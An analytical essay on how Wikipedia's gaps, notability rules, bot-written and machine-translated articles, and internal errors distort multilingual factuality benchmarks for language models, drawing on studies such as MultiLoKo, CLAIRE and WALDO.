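Against native Wikipedia, GPT-4 looked 27 points worse in Bengali than in Spanish. Against the internet, the gap vanished. Gemini Pro's gap between the same two languages shrank from 17.5 points to less than one. Arabic behaved quite differently. GPT-4's gap between Spanish and Arabic was 6.5 points against Wikipedia and 6.8 against the internet, while Gemini Pro's was about 14 points either way. Changing the reference raised the Arabic and Spanish scores by similar amounts, so missing facts in Arabic Wikipedia don't explain why Arabic scored lower. (Another table in the paper puts GPT-4's Arabic internet score at 92.2, which would reduce the remaining gap to about 5 points.)

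The last column follows from the equation for the support score. If the internet labels are correct, the internet score is p, the true-claim rate. The Wikipedia score is S = pc + (1 − p)e. The two sets of labels agree whenever Wikipedia supports a true claim or fails to support a false one, so their agreement is G = pc + (1 − p)(1 − e). Adding the two equations eliminates e and leaves

c = (S + G + p − 1) / 2p

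For GPT-4 in Bengali, this is (0.612 + 0.627 + 0.975 − 1) / 1.95, or 0.62. Bengali Wikipedia therefore did not support nearly four in ten of GPT-4's true claims, compared with about one in ten for the Spanish and Arabic editions. False claims that Wikipedia appeared to support add less than one point to any of the six scores.

The facts missing from the Bengali pages were also missing from other Bengali Wikipedia articles, so a better search would have found almost no further support for GPT-4's claims. When the annotators could use the whole native edition instead of one page, GPT-4's score rose by about 3 points in Spanish and 5 in Arabic, but by only 0.4 in Bengali.

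Article length doesn't fully account for the shortfall. On average, the Wikipedia pages contained 392 facts in Spanish, 318 in Arabic and 277 in Bengali. The Bengali pages had only 13 per cent fewer facts than the Arabic ones, but Bengali Wikipedia supported a much smaller share of the models' true claims. Perhaps a few long Bengali articles raise the average while many are very short, or perhaps the Bengali articles contain different facts from those the models mention. If the second explanation is right, a simple adjustment for article length may not be enough to correct the scores.

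### Local and international people

The best reference also depended on the person. Kim and colleagues compared the labels from each edition with the internet labels. Spanish Wikipedia gave more accurate verdicts than English Wikipedia on locally popular people, while English Wikipedia did better on internationally unpopular people. Arabic Wikipedia was also better than English Wikipedia for locally popular people, but English Wikipedia was better for both internationally popular and internationally unpopular people.

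In Bengali, the English edition did better in all four groups, including local people. It was still less accurate for local people than for international figures, so neither encyclopedia was a good reference for a Bengali biography of someone from the region. The usual argument for native editions, that local editors know local subjects, seems to hold only where there are enough editors to write the articles.

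A benchmark's choice of people can favour one reference over another. English Wikipedia would look like the best reference for obscure international figures, while Arabic Wikipedia might look best for Arab celebrities. If a test set covers a different mix of people in each language, that difference alone could create a gap in scores between languages.

### What 32 biographies can establish

The comparison between references is much more reliable than the comparison between languages. The share of GPT-4's Bengali claims that annotators marked as supported rose from 61.2 to 97.5 per cent when they could look beyond one Wikipedia article. The same annotators checked the same claims both times, so the choice of annotators can't explain the rise.

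But each language had its own 32 biographies, about different people, and averages over so few can shift substantially by chance. In one set of 44 English biographies that Shafayat and colleagues examined, individual human scores had a standard deviation of 24 points. If scores varied that much here, an average over 32 people would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 6. Gemini Pro's 14-point gap between Spanish and Arabic would then be a little over two standard errors. GPT-4's 7-point gap could easily arise by chance, although its scores are so close to 100 that they probably vary less.

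The 32 Bengali biographies also don't look typical of Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, which covered 100 people per language. There, GPT-4 scored 82.9 per cent in Spanish and 72.0 in Bengali against a single native article, a gap of 11 points rather than 27. Bengali Wikipedia must have supported a larger share of the true claims in that dataset, because with c at 0.62 and almost no false claims accepted, the score could not have reached 72. The 0.62 figure therefore applies to one set of people and answers, and using it as a general correction for Bengali would be a mistake.

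The scores for the larger dataset leave out biographies that the annotators judged irrelevant. This exclusion matters most in Bengali. The table shows the outcomes of the 100 requests to each model.

| Model and language | Relevant | Irrelevant | Refused | Claims per relevant biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 72 | 1 | 27 | 81 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 63 | 8 | 29 | 62 |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 68 | 29 | 3 | 46 |
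| Gemini Pro, Spanish | 62 | 27 | 11 | 79 |
| Gemini Pro, Arabic | 61 | 37 | 2 | 71 |
| Gemini Pro, Bengali | 60 | 40 | 0 | 59 |

GPT-4 refused 27 requests in Spanish and only 3 in Bengali, where it produced 29 irrelevant biographies instead. The published score doesn't reflect this serious weakness in Bengali. It is unclear from the paper's description of the 32 biographies whether the researchers applied the same exclusion there. If they did, the equal internet scores in Spanish and Bengali mean only that GPT-4 was equally accurate when it wrote something relevant.

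The Bengali answers were also shorter. Since accuracy tends to fall as a biography goes on, a 46-claim biography may be more accurate than an 81-claim one because it stops sooner. Equal accuracy per claim therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 knew as much in Bengali as in Spanish.

The internet is incomplete too. A claim may be true even though no web page confirms it, and there is far less text online in Arabic than in Spanish, so some of the remaining Arabic gap could come from true claims that the annotators couldn't confirm. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because Bengali has even less text online and its internet scores matched the Spanish ones. But the people differed here too, and facts about a well-known Indian politician may be easy to find in English.

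### Newer models and the same encyclopedias

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are out of date, so their internet scores don't indicate how accurate current models are in any of these languages. The problem with the reference is likely to last longer, because a newer model that knows more about a person will probably include more obscure details, and a short article will support a smaller share of them. The model's share of true claims could rise while its support score stayed flat or fell.

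In the recent RiDiC study, three models wrote about rivers, disasters and cars in English and Chinese. Braslavski and colleagues found that even leading models hallucinated. To have enough evidence for checking, they dropped stubs and any article under 200 characters, and for the least-viewed subjects they also collected every Wikipedia page that linked to the article. These steps should prevent many true claims from counting as hallucinations, but they also bias the test towards better-known subjects, as the researchers acknowledge. Of the 1,000 rivers they kept, 280 still had no Chinese article.

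## Notability: who gets an article, and therefore who gets asked about

A Wikipedia edition may lack an article because no volunteer has written it yet or because the edition's rules exclude the subject. Wikipedians call a subject notable if it merits a separate article under those rules. Each edition has its own rules, so a novelist can be notable in the German edition but not in the English one. Most factuality benchmarks take their subjects from Wikipedia, so these rules also help determine which people appear in benchmark questions.

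### Notability, importance and fame

Under the English Wikipedia's notability guideline, editors presume that a subject merits an article if reliable, independent sources have discussed it directly and in detail. A book-length history of IBM counts as detailed coverage, but a newspaper's passing mention of Three Blind Mice, Bill Clinton's high-school jazz band, does not. Editors generally expect more than one source, though there is no fixed number. Even if a subject meets these criteria, they may decide after discussion to cover it in a larger article.

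This makes notability different from importance. A midwife may have mattered a great deal to her district even if nobody published anything about her. Brief fame isn't enough either, because the guideline discourages biographies of otherwise obscure people whom the press covered for a single event. An article should come only after its subject has received sustained outside attention, which is why the guideline calls Wikipedia a lagging indicator.

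Notability also has a limited effect on coverage, because it influences whether a subject has an article, while other rules govern what goes into that article. In the formula for the recognition rate, c = a × d × r, notability rules change a but leave d mostly unchanged. An edition may also describe a subject that has no article of its own. The German edition, for example, usually puts all the characters of a fictional world into one article, as with *Star Wars*. A checker that reads only articles named after the subject would treat most of those characters as missing.

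### How the German rules differ

Gilbert, in *›Wikability‹* (2024), examined how the German edition decides which authors deserve an article. Its rules are among the most detailed of any edition, with separate criteria for many fields. The table compares the German criteria for authors with English practice.

| | English edition | German edition |
|---|---|---|
| Rules introduced | 2006 | 2004 |
| Main approach | Independent sources that discuss the subject in detail, plus guidelines for some fields | Separate criteria for each field |
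| Books an author needs | No number in the general guideline | Two of fiction or four of non-fiction, from a regular publisher |
| Self-published books | Not evidence of notability | Count if, for example, academic libraries hold them at five locations across at least two regional networks |

Neither the German nor the English set of written rules is simply stricter than the other. A novelist who has published two novels with a regular publisher but has never had a review meets the German criterion and fails the general English one. A novelist whose only book drew long profiles in several newspapers would pass in English but fall one book short in German. She might still get a German article, because the German criteria are sufficient but not necessary, and her supporters could point to other evidence, such as an entry in a recognised reference work.

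Gilbert considers German deletion policy much stricter in practice than that of other editions. One possible reason is that even unregistered users can propose an article for deletion there. Editors then argue for up to seven days, and an administrator decides based on the strength of the arguments, not the number of votes.

German editors also rejected a proposal to accept an article in another edition as proof of notability. They argued that Wikipedia is not a source and feared that laxer editions would weaken their standards. Those are good reasons, but the decision also helps keep the editions' selections of subjects different. It may partly explain why the German and English editions share so few subjects, although differences in what volunteers like to write about probably matter more.

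The rules don't necessarily express what speakers of a language think an encyclopedia should contain. *Templates and sovereignty* (Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 15 important rules in the English, Spanish, Arabic, French and Dutch editions. It found that a very small number of editors had decided when a page counted as official policy, often while the communities were much smaller than they are now, although all five editions describe their rules as products of consensus.

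### People whom published sources miss

A notability rule that depends on published sources also depends on whom earlier publishers chose to cover. An essay on the history site Bunk makes this point about women, whom writers considered unworthy of attention for most of history. An editor can apply the English guideline fairly and still find too few sources for an article about a woman her contemporaries ignored.

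The same rule works against people known mainly through speech and performance. Gilbert notes that a preference for printed sources disadvantages oral cultures, and that the German book count disadvantages performers, playwrights whose work is staged but not published, and poets who publish first in magazines. A storyteller may be known across a region without having published a book. Jankowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which attempts to admit evidence from oral cultures met resistance.

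In practice, printed sources also have to be easy to find. The English guideline accepts sources in any language, including offline ones, and requires only that they exist. Once someone challenges an article, however, merely asserting that sources exist seldom persuades anyone. In 2013 an editor of the English edition proposed deleting the article on Ștefan Hrușcă, calling him a "not notable seasonal Hungarian folk singer". Hrușcă is Romanian, and his Christmas carols are famous in Romania. Other editors corrected the mistake and produced coverage from major Romanian media. A singer whose press coverage sits in an unscanned newspaper archive would be harder to defend in a week-long deletion discussion.

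The German library test has a similar bias. It counts academic libraries, whose catalogues editors can search together online, and leaves out public libraries, where popular fiction is more common. Gilbert thinks this is probably because Germany has no equivalent search tool for public libraries.

Studies of deletion show some of these pressures, though they disagree about how unfair the results are. *Notable enough?* (2023) analysed biographies that editors of the German edition proposed for deletion in 2020. Editors questioned women's biographies more often than men's but did not delete them more often. For the English edition, Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023) argued that editors apply the notability rules to academics unequally by race and gender. XOR'easter reviewed their paper in a research roundup for *The Signpost*, the English edition's community newspaper, and was sceptical of that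 finding (XOR'easter and Bayer, 2023). Studies of deletion cannot count the articles that people never tried to write, perhaps because they expected a fight over sources.

### Articles written by bots

The second-largest Wikipedia, after the English one, is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Programs called bots wrote most of its articles, which outnumber the German edition's 3.2 million. A bot can turn each row of a database of villages or rivers into a short article by filling in a few standard sentences. The Swedish, Dutch, Polish and Italian editions also have many bot-written articles, but the German one does not.

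An article that a person wrote and other editors let stand is at least weak evidence that somebody found the subject worth the effort, whereas a bot-written article shows only that the subject was in a database. Article counts are therefore a poor measure of how many subjects an edition's volunteers have judged notable, and an even worse one of how many facts a benchmark could check there.

Suppose a model makes the same number of true claims about each of 1,000 rivers. In one edition, a bot has written an article on every river, and each article supports 10 per cent of the claims about its river. Another edition has articles on 200 of the rivers, all written by people, and each supports 70 per cent. The smaller edition supports 14 per cent of all the claims, while the bot-written one supports 10 per cent.

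Bots also distort a common way of choosing test subjects, which is to measure fame by the number of editions with an article. A stream may appear in several editions because several bots used the same kind of database. The count is more reliable for people than for places, since bot-written articles are largely about geography.

### One population, four ways to choose

Benchmark designers usually choose subjects that appear in every edition, appear in only one, are popular locally, or come from English questions that the designers then translate. This choice can change the gap between languages even if the model, translation and grading stay the same.

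The table illustrates this with an invented population of a hundred people and a world with only two editions, English and Bengali. Its last two columns give the share of questions about each group that a model answers correctly.

| Group | People | Articles | Correct in English | Correct in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-famous | 10 | Both editions | 90% | 75% |
| Known mainly in the United States | 40 | English only | 70% | 40% |
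| Known mainly in Bengal | 20 | Bengali only | 40% | 60% |
| Known only in their own districts of Bengal | 30 | None | 10% | 15% |

If a test asks equally many questions about each person it selects, the four ways of choosing give these results. (There are two rows for subjects in only one edition, since the result depends on which edition that is.)

| Whom the test asks about | People | English score | Bengali score | English lead |
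|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| Subjects in every edition | 10 | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Subjects in the English edition only | 40 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Subjects in the Bengali edition only | 20 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Locally popular subjects, chosen separately for each language | 40 in English, 20 in Bengali | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Subjects of English questions, translated into Bengali | 50 | 74 | 47 | 27 |

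The same model scores 30 points lower in Bengali on one test and 20 points higher on another. None of the tests drawn from Wikipedia includes questions about the 30 people without an article. The model can answer very few questions about them in either language, so leaving them out raises every score.

Requiring an article in every edition lets researchers compare references for the same people, but it leaves few people to choose from. Chataigner and colleagues selected their 485 people this way, using 19 editions. The smallest, Javanese, had about 73,000 articles at the time, compared with 6.8 million in English. A Bengali novelist with long articles in the other 18 languages would be excluded if the Javanese edition had none. The measured gaps therefore apply to internationally famous people, many of them American, and may be larger or smaller for people known mainly where the language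 is spoken.

The opposite approach is to choose subjects from a single edition. The benchmark ECLeKTic does this to test whether a model can transfer a fact from one language to another. This approach would be a poor way to compare overall accuracy between languages, because the choice of edition largely determines which language scores highest.

Translating English questions is the cheapest method and a very common one. Everyone gets the same questions, but they are about subjects that English-language sources considered worth recording. (Tests drawn from Wikidata have a filter of their own if they include only people whose names it records in the test language.)

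### Local questions in 31 languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) directly compared local questions with translated ones in *MultiLoKo*, a benchmark with 500 questions in each of 31 languages, including English.

For each language, they started from the 6,000 Wikipedia pages that readers visited most between 2016 and 2021 and sampled a passage of about 3,000 characters from each page they used. Annotators then rated the topic's locality from 1 to 5. A local radio station would get a 1, a national politician unknown abroad a 3, and Cristiano Ronaldo a 5. The researchers discarded topics rated above 3. (An appendix has them discarding everything rated 3 or lower, but that would remove the local topics the benchmark was built to collect, so it is presumably a slip.)

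Native speakers wrote questions about the remaining passages. Each question had to have one short answer that would not change over time, and had to require combining information from different parts of the passage. A second group reviewed the questions, and two more annotators then answered them. The researchers dropped any question if either annotator disputed the original answer or found the wording ambiguous.

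Translators then put the local questions from the 30 other languages into English, and the English questions into each of those languages. For Bengali, this gives four sets of results: the Bengali questions and the English questions, each asked in both languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev calculated four measures from sets like these.

- Exact match is the percentage of answers that match an accepted answer word for word, after some tidying of punctuation and stock phrases.
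- The gap is the difference between a model's best and worst languages on their own local questions.
- The mother tongue effect is the score on local questions in their original language minus the score on the same questions in English.
- The locality effect is the difference, within one language, between the scores on local questions and on questions translated from English.

The paper defines the sign of the locality effect inconsistently. In one place a positive number means that the model did better on local questions, and in another it means that the model did worse on them. The first definition is almost certainly right, because it fits the published results. Hupkes and Bogoychev report that their 11 models rank the same on local and non-local questions. Under the first definition, a model's non-local score is its average local score minus its average locality effect, and this reproduces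 the ranking exactly. Adding the effect instead would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet above two Llama models. The table below uses the first definition and shows the three best models on the public half of the benchmark, which has 250 questions per language.

| Model | Average exact match | Gap | Average mother tongue effect | Locality effect, lowest and highest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 | 6.1 | −21 to +15 |
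| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 39.2 | 6.4 | −13 to +17 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 | 3.1 | −22 to +14 |

These models are old, but the last column will stay useful for longer as evidence of how such tests behave. In one language, GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on local questions than on translated English ones, and in another it scored 14 points higher. With 250 questions in each set and scores around 34 per cent, the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the largest differences. Yet the average locality effect for each of these three models was below one point, because the positive and negative effects cancelled out.

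Translated questions can therefore rank models well even when they rank languages badly. If translation raises every model's Swedish score by ten points, the order of the models doesn't change, but the models look better at Swedish than they are. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between the two orderings of languages ranged from 0.45 to 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. A developer who used the translated questions to decide which languages needed more work could easily pick the wrong ones.

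Most languages had a positive mother tongue effect, meaning that models answered local questions better in the local language than in English. Strict grading could explain some of this, since chat models were especially prone to adding extra words in English. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this so much that the researchers left it out of this comparison.) But Llama 3.1 405B, a version without chat training that mostly kept to the required format, had the largest effect of the three models in the table. Models are therefore not always most accurate in English, and a test about internationally famous people could miss this.

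The models' knowledge also overlapped less across the two languages than the averages suggest. Of the local questions they answered correctly in at least one language, even the best models answered only 46 per cent correctly in both.

Hupkes and Bogoychev also compared human translations of the questions with Google Translate's, and every model scored lower on average with the machine translations. Gemini lost 4.4 points on average and 21.6 in its worst language. A translated test can therefore create a gap between languages because the translation software is weaker in some of them.

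Notability still affects MultiLoKo because all its questions come from Wikipedia pages. A person whom the Bengali edition leaves out can't appear in the Bengali set. The benchmark also treats each language as having one locality, although the Spanish questions may concern Spain, Mexico or Argentina.

### Local questions are not equally hard

A serious objection to local question sets is that nobody can make them equally difficult. Different people write them about different subjects, so a low score in Bengali may only mean that the Bengali questions were harder. Difficulty probably varied in MultiLoKo, where Tagalog had the second-highest average score of all 31 languages, ahead of Spanish and French. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions.

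The page selection may add to the problem. Six thousand pages are about 3 per cent of today's Bengali Wikipedia but less than 0.1 per cent of the English one, so the Bengali selection probably includes more articles that few people read. Less popular subjects seem harder. Across all models, the average score was 24 on the public half of the benchmark, which uses the most visited of the selected pages, and 21 on the hidden half, which uses the least visited. The average gap between the best and worst languages was smaller on the hidden half, at 34 points compared with 37 on the public half.

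Translating English questions doesn't solve this, because the same question can still be harder in one language than in another. A question about an American state governor is local in English but foreign and obscure in Bengali.

Asking the same local questions in English helps to separate the difficulty of a question set from a model's skill in the language. When Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the sets from easiest to hardest, the Bengali one came 26th in Bengali and 4th in English. The questions can't have been unusually hard, so the low Bengali score must come from the models' weakness in Bengali or from the grading of Bengali answers. Grading is a real possibility because the researchers discovered late that their software wasn't removing Urdu punctuation, which had lowered GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores. The Russian set came 7th in Russian and 21st in English, so models seem to have known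 those facts mainly in Russian.

The two-way translation also makes a fairer overall comparison possible. Write s(Q, L) for the score on questions written for language Q and asked in language L, with b for Bengali and e for English. The average effect of asking in Bengali instead of English is

D = ½ { [s(b, b) − s(b, e)] + [s(e, b) − s(e, e)] }

Each pair of square brackets compares accuracy in the two languages on the same set of questions, so a set that is harder in both languages by the same amount doesn't affect D. In the invented population, questions about people known mainly in Bengal give 60 − 40 = 20, and questions about people known mainly in the United States give 40 − 70 = −30. D is therefore −5, meaning the model is 5 points less accurate in Bengali when both kinds of local question count equally. The gap is 10 points when each language has only its own questions, and 27 when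 all the questions come from English. Equal weighting is a choice, and a benchmark for users in Bengal might reasonably give more weight to questions about Bengal.

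## Errors and contradictions in the reference itself

Even a benchmark with well-chosen subjects can check answers against an article that contains errors, like the imagined Bengali article that misprints Gabriela Mistral's birth year. A false statement in the reference lowers the recognition rate c, as a missing fact does, but unlike a missing fact it can also raise the false-support rate e.

### Wrong, outdated and contradictory statements

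An outdated statement in the reference affects the score the same way as a wrong one. A model that correctly named the winner of San Francisco's latest mayoral election would have been marked wrong against most of the editions that named the city's mayor. An editor could have prevented this by adding a date, because a statement about who was mayor in 2015 does not become outdated.

Sometimes the reference contains both correct and incorrect versions of a fact, in two articles or in two language editions. The verdict then depends on which passage the checker uses. If it uses the correct passage with probability q, it accepts the true claim with probability q and the matching false claim with probability 1 − q. If the reference contains only the incorrect version, q is 0.

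Let w be the share of a model's true claims that clash with a false statement in the reference, and v the share of its false claims that repeat one. If the checker would otherwise have judged all of these claims correctly, c falls by w(1 − q) and e rises by v(1 − q). The support score changes by

ΔS = (1 − q) [ (1 − p)v − pw ]

Errors in the reference usually lower an accurate model's score, because the proportion p of its claims that are true is high, but they can raise the score of a model that learned the same errors from the reference.

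### How often English Wikipedia contradicts itself

Contradictions are hard to count because any sentence in Wikipedia might conflict with a sentence in one of seven million other articles. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a program that searches for contradictions. A language model looks up passages related to a fact, chooses what to search for next, and scores how likely it is that something in Wikipedia contradicts the fact. It can also check whether two passages are about different people with the same name.

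Semnani and colleagues drew 700 atomic facts at random from English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and a manual check confirmed contradictions for 23, or 3.3 per cent (99 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0). The researchers describe the result as "at least 3.3%" because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

The share of sampled statements that another article contradicts is not the same as the share that are wrong. When two statements contradict each other, the sampled one may be correct, and an error that no other article contradicts isn't counted, however serious it is.

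In one contradiction, the article on Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague, the architect Lúcio Costa, was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gave his birth date as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34. The researchers used CLAIRE to assemble a larger collection of 331 contradictions, mostly from articles on important subjects. Of these, 54.7 per cent were numerical, and in 23 per cent of all 331, the two figures differed by a single unit, often a year.

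(Semnani and colleagues also give figures by subject, from 5.6 per cent for mathematics to 17.7 for history. These are hard to square with an overall rate of 3.3 per cent, and may be shares of the suspected cases, so they are a weak basis for comparing subjects.)

Contradictions in Wikipedia carry over into tests built from it. FEVEROUS is a test in which a program must decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. Semnani and colleagues found that other evidence in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled as supported. One such claim was that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A test designer who started from that table could have labelled the claim as refuted.

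They also examined AmbigQA, a question set whose designers tried to give each question a single clear answer. After turning the questions and answers into statements, they found contradictions for 4.0 per cent of the examples.

Errors at these rates lower c much less than missing facts do. If the reference contradicted itself on 3.3 per cent of a model's true claims, and the checker always chose the wrong passage, c would fall by about three points. GPT-4's Bengali biographies had a c 28 points lower than its Spanish ones when checked against the native editions. Even so, if 2 per cent of an answer key is wrong, a flawless model scores 98 per cent, and any model that scores higher must be repeating some of the key's errors.

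Semnani and colleagues studied only the English edition and left contradictions between languages to future work. No comparable estimate of the error rate exists for the Bengali reference, so we can't yet calculate how much it differs from the English reference's error rate.

### When the editions disagree

Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, made a start on comparing editions. They collected tables from nine geographical articles in English, German, Chinese, Italian and Dutch. To line up the rows, they used Wikidata's identifiers, which are the same in every language (Mount Everest is Q513). They sorted the differences into three classes:

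- invalidity, where a value is incorrect or not credible
- timeliness, where one edition has an old value and another has a newer one
- incompleteness, where the editions record different kinds of information, so that the Italian table of climbers includes gender and the Dutch one includes winter ascents.

Cappa and colleagues illustrate invalidity with the death rate on K2. The Chinese table gave 29.5 per cent and the Italian one 26.5. The German table listed 80 deaths and 302 ascents, from which they calculated 26.4 per cent. But 80 divided by 302 is 26.49 per cent, which rounds to 26.5, so the German and Italian tables agree. Only the Chinese figure differs, and it may come from another year, in which case the discrepancy should be classified under timeliness.

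English Wikipedia gave the height of Everest as 8,849 metres, while another edition gave 8,848. Cappa and colleagues use this as an example of timeliness, attributing the difference to the mountain's growth of about two millimetres a year. At that rate, an extra metre would take 500 years, so a new survey or different rounding is a more likely explanation.

The pilot covered only geography and was too small to estimate how often editions disagree, but it shows that automatic comparisons can mislead. A program that looked for identical numbers would report three different death rates for K2, when there are only two and both may be correct.

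### Failures of whole editions

Estimates based on randomly chosen facts rely on errors being scattered, but in some editions a few people or programs have introduced errors across hundreds or thousands of articles.

The best-documented case is the Croatian Wikipedia. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) describes how nationalist administrators controlled the edition for about a decade, inserting disinformation and using extra accounts to make their support look larger. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's report on the case in 2021. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* cites examples including claims that the European Union had used propaganda to trick Croatians into joining, and an invented term, "yugocommunism", for an alleged communist conspiracy against the Croatian nation.

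Anyone who used that edition as the native reference would have marked down accurate Croatian answers on these subjects and accepted answers that repeated the disinformation. The effect on scoring was probably much smaller for subjects such as chemistry or rivers. Benchmark designers usually freeze a copy of Wikipedia so that others can repeat their tests, so the errors would have remained in the benchmark after editors corrected the articles.

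Having many articles did not protect Croatian Wikipedia from errors. It has about 237,000, more than the Bengali edition, but in 2014 fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month there. The number of active editors may be a better guide to the risk of errors than the number of articles.

In 2020, readers discovered that one of the Scots Wikipedia's most prolific contributors did not speak Scots and had written thousands of articles in what was largely English with altered words and spellings. Many of the facts in those articles may still have been correct. The main risk of using such an edition as a reference is a lower c, because a checker may fail to match a claim in good Scots to a passage in invented Scots.

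Machine translation can damage both the language and the facts. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that between 40 and 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text.

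In September 2025 the committee that oversees Wikipedia's languages decided to close the Greenlandic edition. MF-W (2025), who posted the decision, wrote that most of its articles were short or unintelligible and that translation programs had often produced nonsense. Only one active administrator remained to delete such text. One article gave Canada 41 inhabitants, according to *AI and Machine Translation Create Error-Ridden Wikipedia Articles in Vulnerable Languages*, kawera's summary of a magazine report.

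Newer translation software writes more fluently, which can make its mistakes harder to notice. 404 Media reported that AI translations had swapped sources, added unsourced sentences, or added paragraphs that cited unrelated material. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) reports that editors responded by restricting some contributors who were paid to produce these translations. English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write articles in March 2026, but it still allows machine translation from other editions.

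Translated articles also make the editions less independent. If an error in an English article passes into ten translations, eleven editions agree on it, and the error would rank as well confirmed in a benchmark that counts agreeing editions. A good translation adds coverage, so banning translated text from references would make some scores less accurate. It would help more to know which articles are translations and whether a speaker of the language has checked them.

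### When the training text is also the answer key

Developers train language models on Wikipedia, and benchmark designers then check the models' answers against it. This makes the grading partly circular, because a model may have learned a statement from the same article the benchmark designers use to confirm it.

Errors in the reference can reverse a comparison between two models. In an invented example, an encyclopedia covers 1,000 facts and gets 30 of them wrong. Model A learned from other sources. It answers 900 questions correctly, including 27 of those 30, and its mistakes never match the encyclopedia's. Model B learned from the encyclopedia. It repeats all 30 errors and answers 873 of the other questions correctly. A checker that compares every answer with the encyclopedia, and makes no mistakes in doing so, gives Model A 873 points and Model B 903, although Model A answered 27 more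 questions correctly.

| | True answers | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Real accuracy | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 873 | 0 | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Model B | 873 | 873 | 30 | 87.3% | 90.3% |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B gets the higher score. In the equation, Model A has a c of 0.97 and an e of 0, while Model B has a c of 1 and an e of 0.24.

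The two rows could also be one model answering in two languages. If it learned most of its facts from English text, its English answers would repeat the English edition's errors, while its Bengali answers would contradict errors found only in the Bengali edition. The benchmark would then give English an advantage unrelated to accuracy. The advantage could instead go to a language where Wikipedia makes up much of the available training text, since a model would have few other sources for learning the language or the facts written in it.

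Circularity can raise a model's score even if the reference contains no errors. A biography written from memory of a Wikipedia article will tend to include the same facts as the article, so the checker will mark more of its true claims as supported. A model that learned about the same person from newspapers may be just as accurate but have more claims marked unsupported. This effect on c could well be larger than the effect of shared errors, at least in English, where contradictions are fairly rare. No experiment described so far measures either effect separately.

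In small editions, models can also add to the errors they learn from. A model trained on bad Greenlandic articles produces bad Greenlandic translations, and someone may post those as new articles that later models learn from. Scores on a benchmark based on that edition could rise while the language in the answers got worse.

### Missing facts and conflicting facts

Researchers can avoid circularity by asking about events that happened after a model's training data ends. The model can't answer these questions from memory, so it has to use documents it is given. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test what models do when two language editions differ. Its benchmark, WALDO, has 11,888 questions and pairs English with French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali.

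They began with edits that volunteers had made to the five non-English editions since January 2020. They kept an edit only if it added a fact that was still in the article but not in the English article on the same subject. About 0.3 per cent passed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra then wrote a question about each fact in both languages.

Each model received the non-English and English articles together, in random order, and answered the question once in each language. In the first condition, the English article lacked the fact. In the second, GPT-5.6-Terra had rewritten the English article to include a false version of the fact. For example, where a Japanese article named TV Tokyo as the broadcaster of an interview, the altered English article named Nippon TV. These conflicts were artificial, although the articles and the original facts came from Wikipedia.

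For each model, Ki and colleagues used only questions that covered events after its stated training cutoff and that it got wrong without the documents. That left 3,551 questions for the oldest open models and 968 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Terra judged whether each reply matched the original fact.

When the fact was merely missing from the English article, the five closed models answered almost the same share of questions correctly in both languages. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, did better when the question was in the language of the article that contained the fact, by 12.1 points for Qwen-3, 15.9 for Llama-3.1 and 18.2 for Aya-Expanse. All three have only eight billion parameters, so their size may explain the difference better than their openness.

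When the articles conflicted, every model tended to follow the one in the language of the question. On average, models gave the original fact 55.7 points more often when the question was in the non-English language. The models also had to cite the article they used, and the table shows how often they cited the non-English one.

| Model | Fact missing in English, asked in the other language | Fact missing in English, asked in English | Conflict, asked in the other language | Conflict, asked in English |
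|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 78.6% | 59.0% | 65.6% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 83.7% | 66.7% | 64.5% | 24.9% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 48.2% | 38.2% | 46.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 89.9% | 62.3% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.6% | 94.2% | 78.3% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.2% | 94.2% | 77.4% | 28.0% |
| Grok-4.3 | 97.3% | 94.5% | 80.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 89.9% | 19.7% |

GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, was the best at finding a fact that only one article contained. But when two articles conflicted, its choice between them depended more on the language of the question than any other model's did. Someone asking in Korean and someone asking in English would often have received opposite answers based on the same two articles.

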